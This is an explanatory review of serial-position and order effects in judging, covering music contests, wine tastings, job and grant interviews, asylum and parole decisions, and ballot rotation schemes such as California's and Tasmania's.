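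Ginsburgh describes a two-step method applied to 132 finalists from eleven competitions between 1952 and 1991. The first step predicts each pianist's rank from whether they opened the whole final, whether they played first on any evening, and their sex. The second step compares these predicted ranks with measures of later success, including how many of three record catalogues listed the pianist and ratings by twelve music critics. *Does it Pay to do Well in Competitions?* (2001), an earlier version of the study, reports that rank did affect later success. A bad draw can therefore harm a pianist's career as well as their rank. Sex is a doubtful choice for the first step, though, because it could affect a pianist's career directly and not only through the jury's ranking.

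### Eurovision and New Wave

Haan, Dijkstra and Dijkstra (2005), in *Expert Judgment Versus Public Opinion*, analysed all 758 songs from the Eurovision contests of 1957 to 1997, when juries decided the result and a draw set the running order. They adjusted for each country's usual success, hosting and the type of act. Apart from the opening song, moving from the start of the show to the end improved a song's final placing by 12% of the field, or about two places in an 18-song contest. This was roughly what a country gained by hosting.

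The opening song got about the same bonus as the closing one, and second was the worst position. Bruine de Bruin found a steady rise with no opening bonus, although most of the contests were the same. We would expect an opening bonus if memory mattered, so forgetting may play some part at Eurovision after all. But the opening bonus can't be a general rule, because the opening pianist at the Queen Elisabeth Competition did badly.

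Antipov and Pokryshevskaya found a weaker pattern in the Eurovision finals of 2009 to 2012, the only years with both a random performance order and separate published results for juries and the public. The correlation between performing later and getting a better result was 0.14 for juries and 0.21 for the public. With only 101 songs, the jury figure could be due to chance.

New Wave, the contest for young pop singers, provides clearer evidence. Over 576 performances between 2005 and 2016, moving from first to last in the running order improved a singer's expected placing by 19% of the field, or nearly three places with about 16 singers a day. Without the opening singers, the figure was 16%. Order explained only 3.5% of the variation in placings, so a late slot helps, but a singer still needs to perform well. Some of the effect came from 2013, when the correlation between running order and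 result was 0.62. Excluding that year lowers the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.15, still far more than chance would produce.

It is unclear whether order affects experts less than it affects the public. Haan and colleagues compared 44 national Eurovision finals judged by expert juries with 26 decided by viewers' phone votes, and order mattered more when viewers decided. But Antipov and Pokryshevskaya point out that each country chooses its own method, so the two groups of contests may differ in other ways. Their own data avoid that problem because experts and the public judged the same songs, and the difference between 0.14 and 0.21 was well within what chance could produce. But a sample of 101 songs could easily miss a moderate difference.

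### Why do late performers gain?

Bruine de Bruin's preferred explanation is the direction of comparison. A judge compares each new performer with those who came before, and pays most attention to what is new. If a skater does a spin that no earlier skater tried, the judge gives credit for it, but is less likely to go back and lower an earlier skater's mark for lacking it. When most new features are good, as they should be at a world championship, later performers get higher marks.

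This explanation implies that marks should fall over the sequence when most new features are bad. According to Marris, the decision scientist Dan Ariely raised this as an objection to Bruine de Bruin's finding, which he expected not to hold where faults are more noticeable than merits. If he is right, the explanation is more useful because it can be tested. When weak amateurs perform in a random order, those who appear later should get lower marks.

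In women's gymnastics finals, Joustra and colleagues found that scores rose as the final went on, but found no link between each score and the one before it. If judges compared each gymnast only with the previous one and adjusted that gymnast's mark, scores could still rise, but each would also follow the preceding score. So if comparison explains the rise, it would have to be with the earlier performers as a group.

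Unkelbach and Memmert argue instead that judges avoid extreme marks until they know the range of performances. They call this calibration. An examiner who gives the first student an A can't give a higher mark to a better student later, and one who fails the first student has to fail every equally weak student to be consistent. Early marks therefore stay near the middle, which hurts good performers who go early and helps poor ones.

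Their experiments support this well, because judges saw the same performances at different points in the sequence. In two studies, 85 students and 16 professors graded videos of oral exams. The good performances never received an A when graded first, but received one 11.5% of the time when graded fifth. The poor ones failed 22.4% of the time when graded first and 30.6% when graded fifth. In another experiment, judges watched a single gymnastics routine and rated it bad, average or good. Of those who expected to judge only that routine, 57% chose "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected to judge seven more. Earlier performances can't explain this difference, because neither group had seen any.

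Rotthoff proposes something similar for gymnastics, where execution scores cannot exceed 10. When eight gymnasts perform in a random order, the first has a one-in-eight chance of being the best, so a judge has good reason to leave room for a higher score.

Calibration fits some of the contest results. In the German version of *Come Dine With Me*, five people take turns to cook dinner from Monday to Friday, and over 210 weeks the Monday hosts won much less often than the others. At New Wave, the effect of order was no weaker on the second and third days, when the judges already knew the singers. Calibration could explain this if judges relearn the range each day instead of learning it once. Relearning it each evening would also explain why the second pianist at the Queen Elisabeth Competition does better than the first.

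Eurovision results before 1975 are harder to explain by calibration, because juries handed in their marks at the end, when they already knew the whole range, and still favoured late songs. In one experiment that Unkelbach and Memmert describe as preliminary, waiting until the end removed the effect. To account for Eurovision, they suggest that judges may form a cautious first impression of each performer and adjust it too little afterwards. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to disprove. A better test would be to count how often weak performers finish last when they appear late. This should happen more often if calibration is right, and less often if marks generally rise.

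A third explanation is that judging gets easier with practice, and judges mistake that ease for higher quality. O'Connor and Cheema proposed this in *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?* (2018). In 5,511 scores from the three regular judges of the television show *Dancing with the Stars*, they found that average scores rose over 20 seasons. Guest judges' scores did not rise, according to the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*. If better dancing explained the rise, the guests' scores should have risen too.

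*Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment in which 168 students read ten short stories in random order, one a day, over two weeks. The students tended to rate each story higher than the one before. They said rating had become easier and more enjoyable, but did not believe their ratings had become more generous.

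This is good evidence that scores drift upward slowly, over days, semesters or seasons, but it does not explain much of what happens within a single contest. An Olympic judge who has already marked thousands of routines is unlikely to find the eighth routine of a final much easier to judge than the first. Judging should also get easier during men's finals, yet scores there do not rise. The explanation is more convincing for inexperienced judges, or for a jury learning an unfamiliar concerto.

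Finally, late performers may actually perform better, because they know what they have to beat. Bruine de Bruin acknowledges this possibility in Discover's *And the Last Shall Be First*. In women's gymnastics, difficulty scores did not change with place in the order, so there is no sign that late performers switched to harder routines. But Joustra and colleagues could not rule out that they performed the same routines more cleanly. They suggest that men might have the same advantage but lose it by performing worse under pressure.

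The video experiments show that judges can create an order effect even when the performances are identical, but not how much of the effect in a real contest comes from the judges. A second panel could settle this by marking recordings of a randomly ordered contest, with each judge watching in a different random order. If the late performers still scored higher, that would mean they had performed better. If their advantage vanished, the original order, or perhaps an excited audience, must have influenced the first panel.

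Late places do not always help, even with expert judges. Reimão, Sabbadini and Rego (2025), in *Serial Position Bias Among Experts*, studied the technical challenge in *The Great British Bake Off*, where judges taste amateur bakers' dishes without knowing who made them. The judges favoured the first dish they tasted, and the last had no advantage. The same happened in other English-language versions of the show. Ariely's objection might explain part of this, since amateur baking has plenty of faults to notice, but then marks should keep falling with each dish, not only after the first. Taste may also differ from sight and hearing, because a judge who has eaten one cake is less hungry for the next.

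## Does the first wine in a tasting have an advantage?

The first wine has an advantage when there are only a few wines. People who taste two or three wines and then name a favourite choose the first far more often than chance would predict, even if every glass holds the same wine. In longer tastings, the last wine may have the advantage. Order also affects expert judges, but it is harder to say which place they favour.

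### The same wine in every glass

*Order in Choice Effects of Serial Position on Preferences* (Mantonakis, Rodero and colleagues, 2009) reported an experiment with 142 students and local residents in Ontario. Each person tasted two, three, four or five samples, one at a time, and then named a favourite. They expected different wines made from the same grape, but each person's samples were all the same wine.

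The published test statistics imply that 22 of the 32 people who tasted two wines chose the first, as did 18 of the 33 who tasted three. If order had no effect, about 16 and 11 would have done so. In tastings of four or five wines, people also chose the first more often than the second or third. Only those who scored well on a questionnaire about wine chose the last wine more often than the ones just before it. About 30% of them chose the last.

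The evidence for this late advantage is much weaker. Only about 40 knowledgeable people tasted four or five wines, so 30% is about 12 people, compared with 9 under an even split. Mantonakis and colleagues tested whether choices were spread evenly across all positions, and the first wine's advantage alone could make them uneven.

Using identical samples made this test unusually well controlled, because neither differences in quality nor contrast with a neighbouring wine can explain the result. Only the taster's palate changed. It was fresh for the first sip, which may have tasted stronger as a result, and the experiment can't distinguish that effect from a bias in judgement.

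The design also made order especially likely to affect the choice. People had to name a favourite and could not choose by quality, so a slight leaning was enough to decide it. We can't infer from this result how often people would prefer the first wine to a clearly better one.

### Keeping the favourite or switching

Mantonakis and colleagues explain both advantages with a single process. The first wine starts as the favourite because the taster has nothing to compare it with. The taster then compares each new wine with the memory of the current favourite and keeps whichever seems better. Even when the wines are identical, the taster keeps the favourite in 70% of comparisons.

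The first wine of five has to win four comparisons, so its chance of ending up as the favourite is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%. The last wine has to win only one, so its chance is 30% however many wines are tasted. The table shows the percentage of tastings in which each wine would end up as the favourite.

| Number of wines | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
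| Two | 70 | 30 | | | | 50 |
| Three | 49 | 21 | 30 | | | 33 |
| Four | 34 | 15 | 21 | 30 | | 25 |
| Five | 24 | 10 | 15 | 21 | 30 | 20 |

If the last wine is chosen 30% of the time, it does poorly in a tasting of two but better than any other wine in a tasting of five, even though the taster treats every new wine the same way. With three or more wines, the second does worst because it has to replace the first and then survive every later comparison.

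To fit their data more closely, the researchers assumed that the favourite's edge was larger when the taster had adopted it later, rising to 75% for the third wine and 80% for the fourth. The fit is then almost perfect, but this is weak support for the model because they added the assumption to match results from groups of only 32 to 44 people.

They suggest that people who know little about wine compare the wines less thoroughly. If such a taster compares a new wine with the current favourite only half the time, and otherwise keeps the favourite, each new wine has a 15% chance of replacing it. The first of five wines then ends up as the favourite 52% of the time and the last only 15%, so the late advantage disappears.

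But if less knowledgeable people switch less, they should also choose the first of two or three wines more often than knowledgeable people do. In the experiment they chose it less often. The groups were small enough for this to be chance, but it casts doubt on the explanation for why the two kinds of taster differ.

Canic and Pachur (2014), in *Serial-position effects in preference construction*, turned the model into a formula and ran computer simulations with up to 20 options. In their version, the taster sometimes keeps the favourite regardless of quality. They call the probability of this choice inertia. Otherwise, the new option's chance depends on its share of the pair's combined quality:

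chance of switching = (1 − inertia) × new quality / (new quality + favourite's quality)

With identical wines the fraction is one half, so a 30% chance of switching corresponds to an inertia of 0.4. Without inertia, meaning the taster's reluctance to switch, the first wine has no advantage even though it starts as the favourite.

In these simulations, differences in quality reduced the last option's advantage. By the end of a sequence, the best option has probably already appeared and is hard to replace. If the model is right, tests with identical wines overstate how much being tasted last helps a wine in a real contest.

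Memory may also play a part. In *Immediate Recognition Memory for Wine*, Johnson, Volp and Miles gave 24 students three wines and then a test sample, and asked whether the sample was one of the three. The students recognised the first wine more reliably than the second. When another 24 students did the same task with abstract black-and-white patterns, they recognised the first pattern least well. The first taste in a series may be unusually memorable, but remembering a wine better doesn't necessarily make people like it more.

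### Seven whiskies in a shop

*In the real world, people prefer their last whisky* (Quigley-McBride, Franco and colleagues, 2018) studied 136 tastings held at a liquor shop in Wellington, New Zealand, between 2002 and 2013. About 30 people attended each tasting and tried seven whiskies without knowing the order. After tasting all seven once, they voted for a favourite. They could then retaste any of them before scoring each out of ten. The last whisky averaged 8.59 and the middle one 8.16.

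The order was not random, because the shop's manager tended to put stronger whiskies later. The tasters liked strong whisky, so the last one may have scored well because of its alcohol. The researchers adjusted for each whisky's strength and age, the number of tasters, and differences between tastings and between individual whiskies. Each later place still added 0.10 points. That adds up to 0.3 points between the middle place and the last, which is most of the 0.43-point gap. Strength explained 18% of the variation in marks, compared with 4% for place.

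This adjustment is sensible, but it can't replace a random draw. A manager who saves the most interesting bottle for the end would produce the same pattern, and a bottle's age and strength are only partial guides to how interesting it is. Allowing for differences between individual whiskies helps, since many appeared at several tastings, but it may not remove the problem entirely.

Drunkenness is a less likely explanation. The last whisky already had an advantage in the first vote, which people cast after a small taste of each. The advantage persisted in the final marks, after people could retry the whiskies in any order.

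The results fit the switching model fairly well. With seven options and a 30% chance of switching, the last should be the favourite 30% of the time and the first 12%, slightly less than an even share of 14%. The second should do worst, and each later option should do better than the one before. The average marks had roughly this shape, dipping from the first whisky to the second and then rising. But a general rise in marks, like the one in figure skating, would look much the same after the first position or two.

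### The first dish on *Bake Off*

If experts keep comparing as they taste, the judges of *The Great British Bake Off* should favour the last dish over the first, and Reimão and colleagues found that they do. The dishes are placed in random order on the judging table, and the judges rank them all.

*Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025) reports that, over 14 seasons, being judged first raised a dish by about one place in a field of ten and made it 14 to 15 percentage points more likely to finish in the top half. Among the other dishes, judging order had no clear relation to rank.

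The lack of any decline after the first dish also counts against loss of appetite as an explanation. According to Stumm in *Sweetest of Studies*, one of the researchers had wondered whether full stomachs or tired taste buds would hurt the last dish, but the data did not support the idea. A fresh palate could still help the first dish if most of the freshness is lost in the first few bites.

The switching model also fits this result poorly. For the last of ten equally good dishes to have no advantage, a judge would have to switch to it only one time in ten, less often than the half-hearted novice in the earlier example. Real differences between the dishes may have hidden a small late advantage. The judges also had to rank all the dishes, not just keep track of a favourite.

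### How consistent are wine judges?

Professional wine judges usually award points, which the competition converts into medals. Hodgson (2008), in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, tested 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received a series of 30 wines that included repeat samples, with three glasses poured from the same bottle. Only about one judge in ten marked the repeats within a single medal group. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine marks ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked.

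In a second paper, *How Expert are “Expert” Wine Judges?*, Hodgson (2009) suggested a weighted kappa of 0.7 as the minimum standard for calling someone an expert. Weighted kappa measures consistency, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Fewer than 30% of the judges in two studies met the standard.

With this much variation, a competition could have a substantial order effect without anyone noticing. Suppose a judge's repeated marks for one wine have a standard deviation of 3 points. If a panel of four tastes the same wine first and again last, the difference between its two average marks has a standard error of about 2.1 points (3 times the square root of 2/4). An order effect would need to be about 4 points for the panel to detect it. With 70 judges, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, so an effect of 1 point would be detectable. A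 2-point advantage for one place in the tasting order could therefore keep some wines from winning a medal while looking like ordinary disagreement to every panel.

Hodgson's repeats may include some order effects. A judge can't taste the three glasses at the same moment, or each one immediately after the same wine, so noise may account for only part of the variation in the marks.

### From favourites to points

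The large first-wine advantage in Ontario probably doesn't carry over to professional panels. A judge who awards points can give two wines the same mark, so a slight preference need not affect the scores. Professional flights are also much longer. Even if a judge kept a running favourite and switched to the new wine 30% of the time, the first of 30 wines would almost never remain the favourite through all 29 comparisons.

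Professionals may instead mark the first few wines cautiously, as the examiners in Unkelbach and Memmert's experiments did. Whether that helps or hurts a wine depends on how the competition uses the marks. *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* also describes a Japanese television contest in which 100 amateur judges voted yes or no straight after each of ten comedy acts, and the show broadcast the top five. A lottery set the order. Going first raised an act's chance of reaching the top five by about 20%, and going last by about 5%.

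Arai and Okazawa, who studied the contest, suggest that judges give early acts a safe default verdict, which is often enough for an act to succeed when half the field does. In a wine competition, a cautious mark could lift a mediocre first wine to bronze and keep an excellent one from winning gold.

Tasting order can affect even expert judges, as the *Bake Off* judges show. Hiding the label and price may not prevent this. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2022) lists a wine's place in the sequence among the sources of bias that can remain in blind tasting.

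Judging each wine separately might reduce the effect of order. *Guiding the consumer evaluation process and the probability of order-effects-in-choice* (Philp and Mantonakis, 2020) reports three experiments in which knowledgeable people were guided either to compare options in pairs, as they would naturally do, or to assess each one in isolation. Order affected their choices when they compared pairs, but had less influence when they assessed each option separately.

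The benefit of scoring wines one by one may have come from the method's unfamiliarity, which made people pay more attention. Quigley-McBride and colleagues report that novices also became less prone to order effects when the guidance didn't match their usual approach. The method wouldn't be new to a professional who has scored wines one at a time for years, so a competition would be safer pouring the wines in a different order for each judge.

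## How much does the previous candidate matter in interviews and hearings?

Candidates do worse when they follow a strong candidate. In two German selection processes, interviewers who had just voted for one person were less likely to vote for the next, by about 6 percentage points in one process and 13 in the other. American asylum judges are also less likely to grant asylum just after granting it to someone else, but the effect is smaller.

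### Scholarships and consulting jobs

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) analyses nearly 38,000 interviews, about 29,000 of them for a German study grant. The grant's selection workshops bring together about 48 first-year university students and eight evaluators, each of whom interviews twelve students over two days. Each student has two interviews and leads a group discussion, and a different evaluator marks each of the three. Marks run from 1 to 10, and a mark of 8 or more counts as a yes vote. To get the grant, a student needs at least two yes votes and 23 points in total.

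The other 8,400 interviews were for jobs and internships at a large consulting company. Interviewers there usually see three candidates in a day and score each from 1 to 3, where 3 is a recommendation to hire. Neither organisation limits how many people can succeed on a given day, so a yes for one candidate does not take a place from the next.

The order of candidates is close to random. The grant programme gives students and evaluators numbers unrelated to ability and matches them using a fixed timetable. At the company, the personnel department sets the interview schedule. Radbruch and Schiprowski checked both processes and found no relation between a candidate's quality and that of the previous candidate.

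The measure of a candidate's quality was the average mark from the other two evaluators. They had not just seen the interviewer's previous candidate, so contrast with that candidate could not have affected their marks. The measure is rough because evaluators often disagree. Its correlation with the interviewer's own mark was 0.36 for the grant and 0.25 for the jobs.

### The candidate before, and all the others

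Every student an interviewer saw had some influence on the others' marks. Students got lower marks when the rest of their interviewer's list was stronger, even if the strong students came later. Later students can affect earlier students' marks because interviewers settle their marks after the last interview, though many write down provisional ones as they go.

The previous student had about three times as much influence on a student's mark as the average other student. The mark fell by 0.09 standard deviations if the previous student was one standard deviation better, and by 0.35 if the student's own measured quality was one standard deviation lower. The previous student therefore mattered about a quarter as much as the student being marked. At the consulting company, the previous candidate mattered about half as much as the candidate being assessed.

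The votes show the same pattern, which statisticians call negative autocorrelation: a yes makes another yes less likely.

| | Study grant | Consulting jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews per evaluator | 12 | usually 3 |
| Average chance of a yes | 37% | 31% |
| Fall in that chance after a yes | 6 points | 13 points |
| The same fall, relative to the average | 15% | 40% |

The effect is probably larger at the company because its interviewers see so few people. In a grant workshop, a yes to one student lowered the next student's chance of a yes by about 10 percentage points in the second and third interviews, but by only about 3 points in the last three.

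The effect persisted in the final decisions even though several evaluators assessed each candidate. Two of each candidate's three assessments came after another candidate's interview. Each additional yes for those two earlier candidates lowered the chance of getting the grant by about 4 percentage points, from an average of 25%, and the chance of a job offer by between 6 and 7 points, from an average of 29%.

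Interviewers who had taken part in many earlier workshops or interview days showed as strong an effect as newcomers, and grant evaluators who had taken a two-day training course did no better than the rest. Breaks seemed to help more. The effect was about half as large when at least an hour separated two interviews, and close to zero when a night did.

### Contrast with a remembered standard

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these results with a model in which interviewers compare each candidate with a benchmark made from memory:

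impression = quality + attention × (quality − benchmark)

The benchmark is an average of earlier candidates, weighted by how easily each comes to mind. Recent candidates and those who resemble the current one get the most weight. A larger gap between the current candidate and the benchmark draws more attention because it is easier to notice.

In the model fitted to the grant data, each step back in the sequence reduced a student's weight by about 70%. For the fourth interview, the previous student made up 72% of the benchmark, the one before 22% and the first 6%. If a student worth 7 points follows students worth 5, 5 and 9, in that order, the benchmark is 7.9 and the student looks weak. If the 9-point student had come first, the benchmark would have been 5.3 and the same student would have looked strong.

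In this model, memories compete, so a new interview makes an older one harder to recall. To test this, the researchers compared students whose interviews had ended equally long ago, 45 to 90 minutes earlier. A student had much less influence if another interview had taken place in between, so time alone cannot explain why influence fades.

Similarity mattered in the same relative way. The researchers counted how many characteristics two students shared, such as sex and field of study, and compared each student with the previous two. A yes to the immediately previous student lowered the current student's chance by about 8 points when that previous student was the more similar one, but by only about 2 points when the student two places back was more similar.

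The consulting interviewers also gave separate marks for analytical skills and for social skills, meaning leadership and teamwork. A candidate's analytical mark depended nearly three times as much on the previous candidate's analytical skills as on their social skills, as we would expect if interviewers were comparing the two candidates directly. The social mark showed a similar pattern, but the difference could be due to chance.

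The model doesn't explain as well why the effect fades during a workshop. With the fitted weights, the previous student's share of the benchmark falls as more students are added, from 100% in the second interview to 77% in the third and 70% in the twelfth, but the observed effect on votes fell by about two thirds. Perhaps evaluators also settle on a firmer standard during a workshop, as Unkelbach and Memmert suggest sports judges do. They would then have to relearn it at every workshop, because experience from earlier ones made no difference.

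### Avoiding streaks

A yes could also make the next yes less likely even if the judge doesn't compare the two candidates. *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) suggests that decision-makers avoid streaks because of the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads. A judge who thinks this way about people would expect a weak case after a strong one.

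Their model represents this belief with an urn. A judge who grants three asylum claims in ten, for example, treats the next ten cases like ten balls, three of them marked "yes". After one yes, two of the remaining nine balls are marked, so the judge expects a 22% chance of another. After two, the judge expects a one in eight chance, or about 13%. The true chance is still 30%. The judge combines this mistaken expectation with the evidence, so the mistake affects the decision most when the evidence is unclear.

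Chen and colleagues found the predicted pattern in three occupations. They studied 150,357 decisions by American asylum judges, whose courts assign cases at random and hear them in the order of filing. The average grant rate was 29%, and judges were only 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The gap rose to 3.3 points when the two cases were of the same type and heard on the same day, excluding judges who almost always decided the same way.

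When a batter doesn't swing, a baseball umpire decides whether the pitch crossed the strike zone. Umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if their previous call was a strike, even when comparing pitches in the same location. The effect was at least ten times larger for borderline pitches than for obvious ones.

The third group was Indian loan officers, who each judged six old loan applications per session in an experiment. When they earned the same for every approval, whether the loan was good or bad, they were 8 percentage points less likely to approve a loan right after approving one. When their pay depended on accuracy, the effect was small and could have been chance. The experiment had a flaw: most sessions contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a bad loan really was more likely after a good one. But nobody told the officers this, and those with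 the most to gain from working it out showed the weakest effect.

Streak avoidance and contrast are hard to distinguish using verdicts alone. The main difference is that someone who avoids streaks expects a weaker case after a yes, before seeing it, while contrast requires seeing both cases. In its simplest form, streak avoidance also depends only on the previous verdict, so an outstanding predecessor would hurt the next candidate no more than one who barely earned a yes, whereas under contrast the outstanding predecessor would hurt more.

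The evidence conflicts on whether the quality of the previous case affects the next decision. Chen and colleagues found that it made no clear difference among asylum judges and loan officers once they accounted for the verdict on that case. Radbruch and Schiprowski found an effect in both of their data sets. Both teams used imperfect measures of quality. A more elaborate version of the gambler's fallacy, in which a clear yes counts for more than a doubtful one, would also predict Radbruch and Schiprowski's German result.

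The evidence from longer streaks is also inconclusive. Asylum judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant a claim after two grants than after two refusals, and 3.7 points less likely after a refusal followed by a grant than after two refusals. The difference between those figures could be chance, so the most recent decision may account for nearly all of the effect. In the German interviews, two yes votes in a row had no effect beyond what each had separately. This is evidence against streak avoidance, as is the finding about analytical skills, unless interviewers expect streaks to end separately for each skill.

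Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out contrast effects. Researchers could separate contrast from streak avoidance by asking interviewers to predict each candidate's quality before the interview. Interviewers who avoid streaks would predict a weak candidate after a strong one, while those who only judge each candidate against the last would have no reason to.

### Balancing the day's marks

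Simonsohn and Gino (2013), in *Daily Horizons*, hypothesized that interviewers try to keep each day's marks similar to their overall marks. An interviewer who usually recommends half of all applicants may hesitate to recommend a fourth person after recommending three that morning, even though four good applicants can easily come on the same day.

A study examined 9,323 interviews by 31 interviewers at an American business school, where applicants were scored from 1 to 5. When the day's average so far was 0.75 points higher, the next applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower. To make up for that, an applicant would have needed about 30 more points on the GMAT, an admissions test. The interviews were not in random order, but applicants' test scores and work experience were not clearly related to the scores given earlier in the day.

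If interviewers balance their marks, each mark should depend on the day's average but not on the order of the earlier applicants. The effect should grow towards the end of the day, when there is little time left to balance the marks. It should affect only the overall score, since few people keep a running count of their marks for communication or teamwork. If interviewers instead contrast each applicant with the previous one, these patterns need not appear, and the effect should show up in the marks for particular skills.

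Simonsohn and Gino found that the pull of earlier scores grew during the day, although they note that contrast might grow too. They found no clear effect on the five separate skill marks and concluded that contrast was an unlikely explanation. For each extra point in the day's earlier average, the overall score fell by 0.088 points and the average skill mark by 0.051. Their conclusion is too strong, because the second estimate is so imprecise that the true effects could be equal.

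There is also a question about the data, which Gino supplied from the school's admissions office. After allegations that data had been falsified in other studies involving Gino, Simonsohn examined the original files. In Many Co-Authors' *Daily Horizons* (2023), Simonsohn reported no sign of tampering, but the school could no longer access its old records to confirm the data.

Balancing may explain the smaller influence of the other students on the list, including those who came later. It cannot explain why the previous candidate had so much more influence than the others in Germany, or why that influence shrank as the interviews went on. An evaluator could contrast each student with the previous one during the interviews and then even out the marks at the end.

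### A caution from parole hearings

An Israeli study of parole hearings is much better known than any of this research, but its order effect is less certain. In *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso reported that the share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost none just before a meal break, then recovered after the break. They suggested that tired judges default to refusing parole. This would be an effect of a case's position in the session rather than of the case before it.

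Weinshall-Margel and Shapard objected that the order was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer tended to come last before a break, and they are less likely to get parole anyway.

Glöckner later showed that the length of cases could also produce such a fall. For example, a judge might have an hour before lunch, take 10 minutes to grant parole and 5 to refuse it, and be able to tell from the file which it will probably be. In this example, half of all prisoners deserve parole, they come in random order, and the judge stops for lunch when the next case won't fit in the time left. A session can then reach a twelfth case only if the first eleven were all refusals, and the twelfth will fit only if it is a refusal too. Even without getting tired, the judge would grant parole in 50% of first cases, 39% of eighth cases, 18% of tenth cases and no twelfth cases over many such sessions.

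Tiredness may still have an effect, but these objections make the size of the fall a poor measure of that effect. Chen and colleagues controlled for the time of day in their asylum analysis, partly because of the parole study. A slow drift in the merits of cases over a session is also less of a problem when comparing neighbouring cases, because it would make neighbouring verdicts more alike, not less.

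### What could organisers change?

From January 2023, the grant programme explained the contrast effect to its evaluators in the briefing before the interviews. It told them that students had a 39% chance of a yes if the previous student got a no, and 33% if the previous student got a yes. It also advised them to go through the students in a different order when settling their marks. Radbruch and Schiprowski found no clear improvement, and their estimates rule out a reduction in the effect of half or more.

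In a simulation, a timetable that put dissimilar students next to each other reduced the dependence between neighbouring votes by about 40%, or by 20% if the timetable was based only on sex. The simulation assumes that evaluators would react to the new order as they did to the old one, which nobody has tested.

Adding independent interviews only slowly reduces the effect of luck in having strong or weak predecessors. The effect falls with the square root of the number of interviews that have a predecessor, so halving it takes four times as many, such as eight instead of two. In the researchers' simulation, both organisations would need about ten assessments per candidate instead of three.

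It takes less work to give extra scrutiny only to cases where it could change the result. The researchers suggest flagging candidates whose outcome depends on a mark given just after an unusually strong or weak candidate. The committee could then discuss those candidates further or arrange another interview.

### When the whole panel shares a sequence

Extra interviews help because each interviewer has just seen a different candidate. A panel that interviews together loses this benefit because its members have all just seen the same candidate.

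Adding panel members does not average out a contrast effect they all share, just as it did not average out the bonus for singing last in the earlier example. A borderline candidate might have a 50% chance of a yes from each member after a weak predecessor and a 40% chance after a strong one. If the members otherwise vote independently and the majority decides, a strong predecessor lowers the candidate's chance of success from 50% to 40% with a single interviewer, to 35% with a panel of three, and to 27% with a panel of nine.

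If the nine members instead hold separate interviews in random orders, and half of all predecessors are strong, each member has an average 45% chance of voting yes. The candidate's chance of a majority is then 38%, whoever comes before them in any one room. Some candidates will still be unluckier than others, but only one in 512 will follow a strong candidate in all nine interviews.

The German data cannot show how large the shared effect is in practice, because no two evaluators met the same pair of candidates in the same order. It may not be large everywhere. Gymnastics judges share a sequence, for example, and the previous score hardly affects their marks. Where contrast does occur, longer breaks and making consecutive candidates less alike might weaken it for each member of a panel. But the members' scores would still be biased in the same direction, as would those of AI judges that react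 alike to the previous item in a shared batch.

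## What did drawing lots and rotating the order achieve?

A lottery gives every candidate the same chance of the best position, but one candidate still gets it and any extra votes it brings. Rotation shares the position among the candidates within each election, so most of the advantage cancels out. It works well when organisers can show different people different orders, as they can with ballots or glasses of wine. A piano final has only one order, so the organisers can choose only how to set it. Some American states could rotate the parties on their general election ballots but have kept an order based on past results.

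### California's alphabet

For statewide offices, California combines a lottery with rotation. Officials draw the random alphabet described earlier and use it to order the names in the first of the state's 80 Assembly districts. In each following district, the top name moves to the bottom. With four candidates, the ballots run ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC and then ABCD again.

Rotation removes almost all of the advantage of being listed first. In a race with seven candidates and 80 districts, three candidates are listed first in 12 districts and the other four in 11. If being listed first adds 2 percentage points and the districts are equally large, the extra district is worth 0.025 points statewide. With a single order for the whole state, the candidate listed first would gain the full 2 points.

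However, moving the names one place at a time mostly keeps the same candidates next to each other. B appears directly below A in every district except those where B comes first. That could matter if some voters mark the wrong line, which Paul Herrnson, a political scientist who testified in a Florida case discussed below, called proximity error. A candidate printed next to a very popular one might get some of the popular candidate's votes by mistake in nearly every district.

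In California's races for school boards and city councils, all voters see the same order of names, and the candidates' only protection is that a lottery sets it. Being listed first raises a candidate's chance of winning these local races by about five percentage points, but it gives major-party candidates for statewide office almost no advantage in November. The state therefore rotates names in some of the elections that need it least, although rotation does help in its statewide primaries.

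The lottery at least changes who is listed first from one election to the next, provided officials draw honestly, which some in Texas may not have done.

### Robson rotation

Tasmania rotates names within each electoral division, so two people voting at the same polling place can receive different ballots. Hawkey (2008) describes the system in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, written for the state's electoral commission. Neil Robson, a member of the Tasmanian parliament, developed the system, and parliament adopted it in 1979.

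Voters number the candidates in order of preference. For the lower house, each party has its own column, and officials print as many versions of a column as it has names. They draw the first order by lot and derive the others from a fixed pattern. A column of five looks like this:

| Place | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | A | B | C | D | E |
| Second | B | D | A | E | C |
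| Third | C | A | E | B | D |
| Fourth | D | E | B | C | A |
| Bottom | E | C | D | A | B |

Each candidate appears in each position once. The printers then collate the papers so that consecutive ballots have different orders. If one party has three candidates and another has four, the printers need 12 versions of the whole ballot to balance both columns.

The main aim of rotation is to share out linear votes, in which a voter numbers the candidates straight down a column. Such voters may have chosen the party with care but have no preference among its candidates. On a single fixed ballot, all their first preferences would go to the top name in the column. With Robson's five orders, each candidate gets about a fifth of those first preferences.

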